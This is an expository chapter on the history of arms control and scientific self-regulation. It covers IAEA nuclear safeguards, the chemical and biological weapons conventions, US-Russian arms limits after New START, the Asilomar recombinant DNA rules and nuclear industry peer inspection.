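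The second promise has no deadline and no inspectors, and non-nuclear members have complained about it at almost every review conference. Many of them accepted this unequal deal because they did not want a bomb for its own sake but feared that a neighbour would build one. Such a country gains by restraint as long as its neighbour is restrained too, unlike in the pollution example, where a country always gains by cheating. Inspections can then reassure each country that the other is not building a bomb. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret enrichment programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other, several years before either joined the NPT.

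### How safeguards work

Each non-nuclear member declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA, along with the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors visit to measure the material and compare it with the accounting records. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it.

The agency cannot look for every missing gram, so it aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

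| Material | Significant quantity | Detect within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Some physicists argue that a skilled weapons designer needs much less, which would make these thresholds too high.

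Suppose a fuel plant starts an accounting period with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should hold 50 kg, but inspectors measure 47 kg. The missing 3 kg need not mean theft, because measurements are imprecise and plutonium sticks to pipes. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, inspectors who tolerate one false alarm in twenty would set the alarm threshold at about 3.3 kg (1.645 × 2), so a 3 kg gap would not trigger an alarm. If somebody had taken 8 kg, the measured gap would exceed the threshold about 99 times in 100.

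Accounting works less well at larger plants, and Oppenheimer's group had worried about much the same problem. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so an error of 1% means a standard deviation of 80 kg. A thief could then take about 260 kg, more than thirty significant quantities, before annual accounting alone had a 95% chance of detecting the loss. The IAEA therefore draws up balances more often at such plants and monitors the process continuously, but it still cannot rely on accounting as it can at a small plant.

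### What India, Iraq, North Korea and Iran changed

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the explosion peaceful, and it had not broken the NPT, which it had never signed. But the test showed suppliers that they could not rely much on promises buyers made as part of a sale. Seven suppliers began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree on lists of equipment that they will export only under set conditions, and each member enforces the lists through its own export controls. The rules are soft law, but buyers have a strong incentive to follow them because those who don't may find no supplier. The group decides by consensus, and politics can override its rules. Since 1992 it has required buyers to accept inspection of their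 entire nuclear industry, but in 2008 it exempted India at the urging of the United States.

Iraq, by contrast, was a member of the NPT under regular inspection. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. The earlier inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared, which was mostly where it should have been. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that addresses undeclared work. A country that accepts it reports on its mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of parts such as centrifuge components. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. About 140 countries apply the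 protocol, but it is voluntary, so the countries that most worry their neighbours can decline it.

North Korea exposed another weakness in the NPT, which is that a country can learn the technology as a member and then leave. Samples that inspectors analysed in 1992 showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused them access to two waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 it froze its plutonium plants in return for an American offer of fuel oil and two power reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003, which the treaty allows on three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but no government has managed to remove the option of leaving.

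The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 over undeclared nuclear work, and the council imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal with six powers lifted most of the sanctions in exchange for strict limits on enrichment and closer inspection than any other country had accepted. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the enrichment limits in 2019.

The IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) recounts. The United States joined the attacks, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. By that November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones,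 the IAEA (2025) reported. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers council action unlikely because both countries can veto it. (It dates the finding of a breach to June 2026, a year later than the two news reports.) Iran's ambassador told the board that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a wider agreement.

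The agency last estimated Iran's most sensitive stockpile, uranium enriched to as much as 60%, at 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency could not establish the stockpile's current size or location. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month, but by September 2026 nobody had verified the stockpile for more than a year.

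The veto that Baruch wanted to abolish protects Iran from new sanctions by the UN Security Council. But Wallace's objection also holds, because the veto did not stop Israel and the United States from attacking Iran without the council's approval. Some American generals had urged similar attacks on the Soviet programme in the late 1940s. The attacks on Iran destroyed equipment and also ended most outside verification.

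### How much credit the treaty deserves

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine have them: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Supporters of the NPT consider this limited spread one of the great successes of international law.

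Sceptics answer that many of the countries on Kennedy's list had an American promise of defence, so they did not need a bomb. South Korea's history supports their case. It started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops. It ratified the NPT in 1975 and soon afterwards dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, when Washington threatened to reconsider the alliance. Taiwan's programme also ended under American pressure. On this reading, the treaty mostly recorded decisions countries had made for other reasons. Barrett's warning about high compliance would then apply to the NPT too.

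Guarantees cannot explain everything either. South Africa had no protector and disarmed when the threats around it receded, and Argentina and Brazil stopped without an American guarantee. Kennedy's figure was also a warning about what might happen, so the gap between 25 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. The effects of the treaty and the guarantees are hard to separate because Washington used its alliances to push countries into the treaty, then learned from inspections whether they were complying. Each would probably have worked less well alone. If guarantees do explain much of the restraint, doubts about American protection could weaken the treaty even if its text stays the same.

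### Narrow deals between enemies

The superpowers found it easier to agree on specific dangers than on the bomb itself. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, the "hotline". It carried text instead of speech so that nobody would mishear or answer too hastily. Operators tested it every hour by sending messages. It needed no other verification because both sides wanted it to work, and their incentives were almost the same as in the cable game. Proposals for a US-China channel for AI incidents usually take the hotline as their model.

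Nuclear testing was harder to regulate. Talks on a complete ban stalled over inspections, with Moscow willing to accept two or three visits a year and Washington wanting at least seven. The dispute was mainly about underground tests, which instruments of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. Explosions in the air, in space or under water were much easier to detect from abroad, through fallout, sound waves and satellites. So in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in those three places but not underground. Each side could check the deal without entering the other's territory. Public anger over radioactive fallout in milk had given the leaders another reason to sign. Fallout declined, but the arms race hardly slowed, since the superpowers kept testing underground. France and China did not sign and tested in the air for years afterwards.

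The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. Neither superpower gave up much, because a missile launched from the ground was cheaper and more accurate than an orbiting bomb. The treaty lets countries visit one another's bases on the Moon but does not provide for inspecting satellites, so each side relied on its own tracking stations. The Soviet Union later tested a missile that would enter orbit but come down before completing a circuit, and the United States chose not to call this a violation. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, and such a dispute is hard to settle without looking inside the satellite.

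American and Soviet captains risked starting a war by accident at sea. Their warships shadowed one another closely, aircraft flew low over decks, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required commanders to keep well clear, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. It set no minimum distance, because the negotiators could not agree on one, and it did not cover submerged submarines, which neither navy wanted to discuss.

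Crews could see for themselves whether the other side complied. Officers from the two navies met privately each year to review complaints, using photographs and logs. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, and the arrangement survived the worst years of the 1980s. Both navies risked losing ships and crews, which helps explain why they kept to it. It did not prevent deliberate confrontation, as in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right of passage.

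The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 led to a rule even faster. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for nearly three days, until after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any country that might be affected by an accident whose radiation could cross borders. Notification is a small burden compared with the accident, and detectors abroad will usually reveal a large release anyway, though they may not reveal who caused it. In autumn 2017 stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which most analyses traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any accident had happened there, and no country has ever reported an accident that released the ruthenium.

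### US-Russian limits after New START

Limits on the arsenals themselves became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal, one of the conditions that Zaidi and Dafoe found missing in 1946. Satellites also helped, because each government could use them to count the other's missile silos. From 1972, a series of agreements capped and later reduced the number of missiles.

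The last of the series, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted a missile. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its nose, which were covered to hide their design. This eased the trade-off that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan, since inspectors learned the number of warheads without learning how to build them. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits.

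New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, Mamrov (2026) reports in *Гатилов* for the Russian state broadcaster. Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Two days after the expiry, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September there was still no nuclear arms treaty in force between the two countries, and the Kremlin was still calling for talks to begin, DeCamp (2026) notes in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

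The immediate risk is that both sides can add warheads to their existing missiles, which is much faster than building new ones. According to Mamrov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva has said that the United States confirmed it was ready to add warheads in this way. Without inspections, each side has to estimate how many warheads the other has added, and cautious planners will assume a high number.

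On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to distrust the Baruch Plan, which would have opened its nuclear programme to inspection while the United States still had its bombs.

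## Chemical and biological weapons: two treaties, one with inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapons for every member. The chemical convention has its own inspectorate, while the biological convention has no inspectors. Both cover dual-use technology, since a plant that makes vaccines or pesticides can resemble one that makes weapons. Comparing the two treaties is an imperfect test of the value of inspection, because the two kinds of weapon also differ in how useful armies find them and how easily a government can hide them.

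### Bans on use, 1899 and 1925

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to fire projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread poisonous gas. No army had such shells yet. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that future weapons might prove decisive without causing needless suffering, according to The Trench, a research site on chemical and biological disarmament. The United States never joined. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound members only in wars with each other, and it stopped applying if a non-member joined the war.

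In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released gas from cylinders instead of shells, as 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes. Cylinders are not projectiles, so Germany could claim to have complied with the declaration's wording. The Allies retaliated with gas, and both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration did forbid.

The next attempt came at a 1925 conference on the arms trade in Geneva, where the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would have no way to respond to a neighbour that had one. Delegates also had no good way to tell a shipment for war from one for industry, as Zanders recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026). They settled for a ban on using gas in war and, at Poland's request, extended it to germ weapons.

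The Geneva Protocol did not forbid making or storing these weapons. It bound its members only towards one another, and many reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy or an enemy's ally broke the protocol. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by a non-profit group concerned with weapons of mass destruction, concludes that this turned the ban into an agreement not to use the weapons first.

Such a rule depends on the victim's ability to hit back. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of gas in the Second World War and did not use them against each other. But Italy used gas in the 1930s against Ethiopia, which had none, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Italy, Ethiopia, Iraq and Iran had all joined the Protocol. Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish citizens, and the Protocol does not clearly cover a government's attacks on its own people.

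### The two conventions compared

The later conventions ban the weapons themselves, and a member may not use them even in retaliation. Both define a weapon by its purpose rather than by a fixed list of substances, banning any germ, toxin or toxic chemical that a country makes or keeps for reasons that are not peaceful or protective. A newly invented poison is therefore illegal as a weapon without any amendment to the treaty. The drawback is that an inspector who finds a dual-use substance has to work out what it is for.

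| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Took effect** | 1975 | 1997 |
| **Members** | 187 in 2024 | 193 |
| **Declarations** | Annual reports, which many members do not send | Compulsory, on weapons, plants and listed chemicals |
| **Inspections** | None | Routine visits, plus challenge inspections of any site |
| **Permanent staff** | A support unit of three in 2024 | An organisation of about 500 |
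| **Response to a breach** | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Suspension of rights, collective measures, or referral to the UN |

The figures for the biological treaty come from Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements.

### The biological treaty and the Soviet programme

President Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. American officials doubted that the weapons would be reliable in battle, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Britain had already proposed dealing with germ weapons separately because a ban on chemical ones was proving too hard to negotiate. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them, partly because they thought they were giving up little.

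The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its records. Yet it ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, that employed more than 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991, according to Wasil and colleagues. In 1979 a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. The full scale of the programme became known only after one of its directors defected to Britain in 1989 and another senior official left for the United States in 1992.

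A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action against itself. No government used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. The council voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation.

After the Soviet programme came to light, governments tried to add verification. A group of experts studied possible methods from 1991, and a second group began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 it had a draft that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and admit investigators if another member accused them. The United States rejected the draft that July. Its ambassador said a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", while honest countries would risk exposing trade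 secrets and research on defences against germ weapons. The other governments did not go ahead without the United States.

Talks resumed after a review conference in 2022. A working group has since drafted proposals for two standing bodies, one to review new science and the other to promote peaceful cooperation. When the group met in August 2026, its chair urged members to move quickly, citing reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), part of a daily record of the talks, reports that negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, by the end of that month. But the group works by consensus, so any one member can block the result, and the agreed paragraphs will have no effect unless the whole report is adopted.

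Iran and Russia had objected in earlier sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and in August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding". Even if the session succeeds, the treaty will have no inspectors, because the draft only sets out what future discussions of verification might cover.

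### How chemical inspections work

Negotiators needed two more decades to agree on chemical weapons. They finished the treaty in 1992, and it opened for signature in January 1993. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each member must declare any chemical weapons it has and destroy them while inspectors watch. It must also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals from the treaty's three lists, called schedules, which rank substances by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

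| | Civilian use | Limits on production | Notice of a routine inspection | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Little or none | One tonne in total per country, for research, medicine or protection | Varies with the facility | Forbidden |
| **Schedule 2** | Some, usually in moderate amounts | None, but plants above set thresholds must declare | 48 hours | Forbidden since 2000 |
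| **Schedule 3** | Large-scale | None, but plants making over 30 tonnes a year must declare | 120 hours | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

The schedules determine which sites inspectors visit routinely, not which chemicals are legal. To reach undeclared sites, any member can request a challenge inspection by the OPCW of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a frivolous request, but only by a three-quarters vote, so the accused country would need 31 governments on its side. In the Security Council, by contrast, one great power can block an investigation. The accused government can still delay the inspectors for up to 108 hours after they land, although they may watch the site's exits in the meantime.

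Routine visits go only to declared plants, so the treaty's main tool against secret ones is the challenge inspection. No government is known to have requested one. A government that did so would have to reveal what it suspects, and a search that found nothing would embarrass it and help clear the accused country.

### Why the chemical industry helped

Chemical companies supported a treaty even though it would send foreign inspectors into their plants. The main American trade association began advising negotiators in the 1980s, and industry representatives from many countries endorsed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. One reason was that governments were likely to inspect civilian plants in any case, since a treaty that covered only armies would have been easy to evade, and companies wanted inspections they could accept. Another was that Iraq had bought materials for its weapons from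 Western firms, which damaged the industry's reputation.

Companies let governments rehearse inspections in working factories and used the results to argue for practical limits. Under the rules that followed, a plant may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection and remove sensitive papers. Inspectors can set their instruments to compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, which shows whether a banned substance is present without revealing the company's recipe. As with the covered warheads under New START, inspectors see only what they need to see. OPCW staff are legally bound to secrecy, and a separate Confidentiality Commission handles disputes over leaks. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) opened with a speech that described the aim as confidence in compliance "while respecting States Parties' legitimate concerns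 about sensitive information".

American drug and biotechnology companies were much warier of the 2001 biological protocol. A living sample can itself be a trade secret, because a competitor could grow more of it. Filtering test results does little to protect that secret if the sample has already left the company's site.

The trade limits gave companies another reason to support the chemical treaty. In 1997 the American association warned that the industry could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Exporters did much of the lobbying for the treaty, and the Senate approved it that April, days before it took effect. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this mechanism, in which a benefit is reserved for members.

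### Declared stockpiles, Syria and hidden weapons

On 7 July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). The original deadline was 2007, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, partly because destroying old munitions safely was slow and communities near the sites objected to burning them. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed the treaty, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

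Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), it joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but chemical attacks continued. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that was identifying those responsible, so OPCW members voted the next year to let the organisation identify them itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights. The penalty was mild, and Russia's veto blocked stronger action by the UN.

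The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successors let inspectors in. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July 2026. In August it verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The Syrian state news agency reported the destruction of a first missile that November (Shatta 2026, in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years, but they could not find and destroy the undeclared weapons until the government changed.

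Russia poses a similar problem. The OPCW and several national laboratories found a nerve agent in samples from the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who fell ill in Russia in 2020. The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of the following year's conference, records that 55 members issued a joint statement about the case. None of them asked for a challenge inspection. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW at first called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated", but later found a riot-control gas, which the treaty forbids in war, in samples from Ukrainian trenches. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (October 2025) warned of a "growing number of allegations" worldwide.

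### How much inspection explains

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential and that its absence allowed cheating under the biological treaty. The Soviet case supports the second point, but the record of weapons use suggests that inspection is not the main reason for restraint. Governments are known to have used chemical weapons repeatedly since the chemical treaty, which has inspections, took effect in 1997, while no government is known to have used germ weapons in war since the biological treaty took effect.

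The limited military usefulness of these weapons explains a good deal of this. Gas can terrify civilians and drive lightly equipped fighters out of shelter, which is how Syria used it, but it has much less effect on troops with masks. Even in the First World War it killed only a small share of those it injured. British records list 180,983 soldiers as gassed, of whom at most 6,062 died, according to The Trench. Germ weapons are even harder to aim or contain. Governments saw little value in germ weapons, which made restraint easy and also helps explain why they accepted a treaty without inspectors.

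Germ weapons are also easier to hide than chemical ones. To fight with gas, an army needs many tonnes of it, as well as filled shells and storage depots. The Polish general who spoke for the ban on germ weapons in 1925 warned that they could be made "more cheaply and with absolute secrecy". Inspectors with the OPCW's powers would therefore probably have found less under the biological treaty than under the chemical one. They might still have found something, because a programme as large as Biopreparat was hard to disguise. When British and American experts toured some of its sites in 1991, after a defector had told them where to look, they saw equipment that did not fit the civilian explanation.

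Inspection made the clearest difference to declared stockpiles. Russia and the United States each destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons while the other still had some, and it seems unlikely that either would have done so on trust alone. The evidence that inspection deters secret programmes is much weaker, especially since no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, the procedure designed to find them.

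### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, a weapon that no army had used on a large scale. The ban is a protocol to an existing convention on conventional weapons, and it also forbids members to transfer these lasers to anyone. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had pressed for a ban for years. The protocol came only just in time, because the United States was developing several such weapons and a Chinese company was already offering one for sale.

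The protocol has no inspectors and does not forbid countries to make or keep blinding lasers. Governments found it easy to accept because they gave up little. Armies kept the lasers they valued for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these cause by accident. A laser that only blinded soldiers added little to what ordinary weapons could do. Officers also had reason to fear that such lasers would blind their own troops, and no civilian industry depended on them. Campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons often cite the protocol as a precedent.

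The ban on blinding lasers applies whether blinding is a weapon's "sole combat function" or one of several, so a country cannot escape it by giving the laser a second purpose, as it could with gas weapons under the Hague declaration of 1899. That declaration was also made in advance, but it failed once commanders decided that gas might break a stalemate. No army has yet had a comparable reason to want blinding lasers.

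## Self-regulation by scientists and industry since 1974

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some of the most promising experiments in their field. No law required compliance, but no violation came to light. Scientists and companies have written rules for themselves many times since, with very uneven results. American nuclear operators built an inspection system that is in some ways tougher than the government's. American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct, but studies of its first decade found no sign that it reduced their pollution. Such rules have lasted best where there were few organisations, misconduct by one would damage the reputation of all, and a funder or regulator could punish those who ignored the rules.

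### The gene-splicing pause and Asilomar

The postponed experiments would have used bacteria to copy recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist warned in 1971 that escaped bacteria might spread the tumour genes, and Berg postponed the experiment. In the 1974 letter, which Berg organised, scientists asked others to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

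In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. Nobody had data on the risk. James Watson, who had signed the letter, wanted to end the pause. On the third evening lawyers warned that laboratories might have to pay for any injuries, which seems to have made the scientists more willing to accept rules.

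Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to match the precautions for each recombinant DNA experiment to a rough estimate of its danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described two kinds of containment. Physical containment keeps bacteria inside the laboratory, and biological containment uses bacteria too weak to survive outside it.

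| Source of the DNA put into bacteria | Laboratory | Host bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Basic hygiene, such as lab coats and no eating | Ordinary strains |
| Cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates droplets | The safest strains available |
| Warm-blooded animals, which are likelier to carry hidden viruses | Also gloves and lower air pressure, so that air flows inwards | Strains shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory |
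| Highly dangerous germs, or genes for toxins | Not to be attempted yet | None considered safe enough |

The two barriers back each other up. The US rules that followed required that no more than about one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria pass on the added DNA outside the laboratory. If a room let out one bacterium in a million (an invented figure), only one in 100 trillion would both escape and pass it on. No such weakened strain existed in February 1975, and researchers needed more than a year to breed one.

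### How the rules took hold in the United States

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were not law, but an institution that ignored them could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without university approval, and the NIH withdrew some of Cline's funding.

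Companies that took no federal money could ignore the US guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to cover these companies, but many scientists lobbied against new laws and none passed. In 1978 Britain required every laboratory, public or private, to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work.

Some American cities also regulated the research. When Harvard planned a new recombinant DNA laboratory in 1976, the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a halt to the riskier experiments and set up a review board of local residents. After hearing both sides for months, the board recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the city made the NIH guidelines, with additions, binding on every laboratory within its limits. The ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away, since Cambridge later became one of the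 world's main centres of biotechnology.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 onwards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest levels of containment. Researchers had tested bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus and found them far less infectious than the virus itself, and nobody had traced an illness to recombinant DNA. The guidelines were one practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because they began strict and regulators had a procedure for loosening them as they learned more.

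Greenspon credits Asilomar with letting the science develop safely and notes its reputation for restoring public trust. Critics thought the scientists had chosen an easy version of the problem, because the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda. Few ecologists attended, and nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. The people who wrote the rules would also do the experiments, and the biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to agree in four days. But while Soviet scientists took part, their government was building Biopreparat, which applied the new genetics to weapons.

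### Gene-edited babies and mirror life

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing genes. He intended the edit to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

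That declaration could not be enforced. Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan to implant edited embryos, and some advised against it, but none disclosed it publicly. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could splice genes, and most of them depended on a handful of public funders. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and a single scientist with private money and access to fertility patients could break the consensus without any funder's consent.

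In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror life", which they thought was at least ten years away. Many of life's molecules could exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, but known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists asked researchers not to make such an organism, and funders not to pay for one, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

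At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, participants discussed which research to restrict. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, would help to manufacture such drugs but would also be a step towards a mirror bacterium. Restraint has required little sacrifice so far, as with blinding lasers, because nobody can yet build a mirror cell and no industry depends on one.

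### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

An accident at one company can damage its whole industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King treat this shared risk as a kind of commons, like a fishery that any one boat can damage. They quote the first chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), who said that each American nuclear operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". The operators founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

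INPO relies on inspection by peers. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies, each inspection team has about 20 people, a third of them permanent staff and the rest on loan from the industry. The team spends two weeks studying a plant's data and two weeks on site, where it examines maintenance, training and management and watches operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO inspects each site this way every two years.

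INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the grades, but once a year INPO's president reveals them privately to the heads of all the utilities. About 40% of plants received a 1, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 has to explain it on the spot, while a 5 leads to a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges plants with good grades less. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its coverage.

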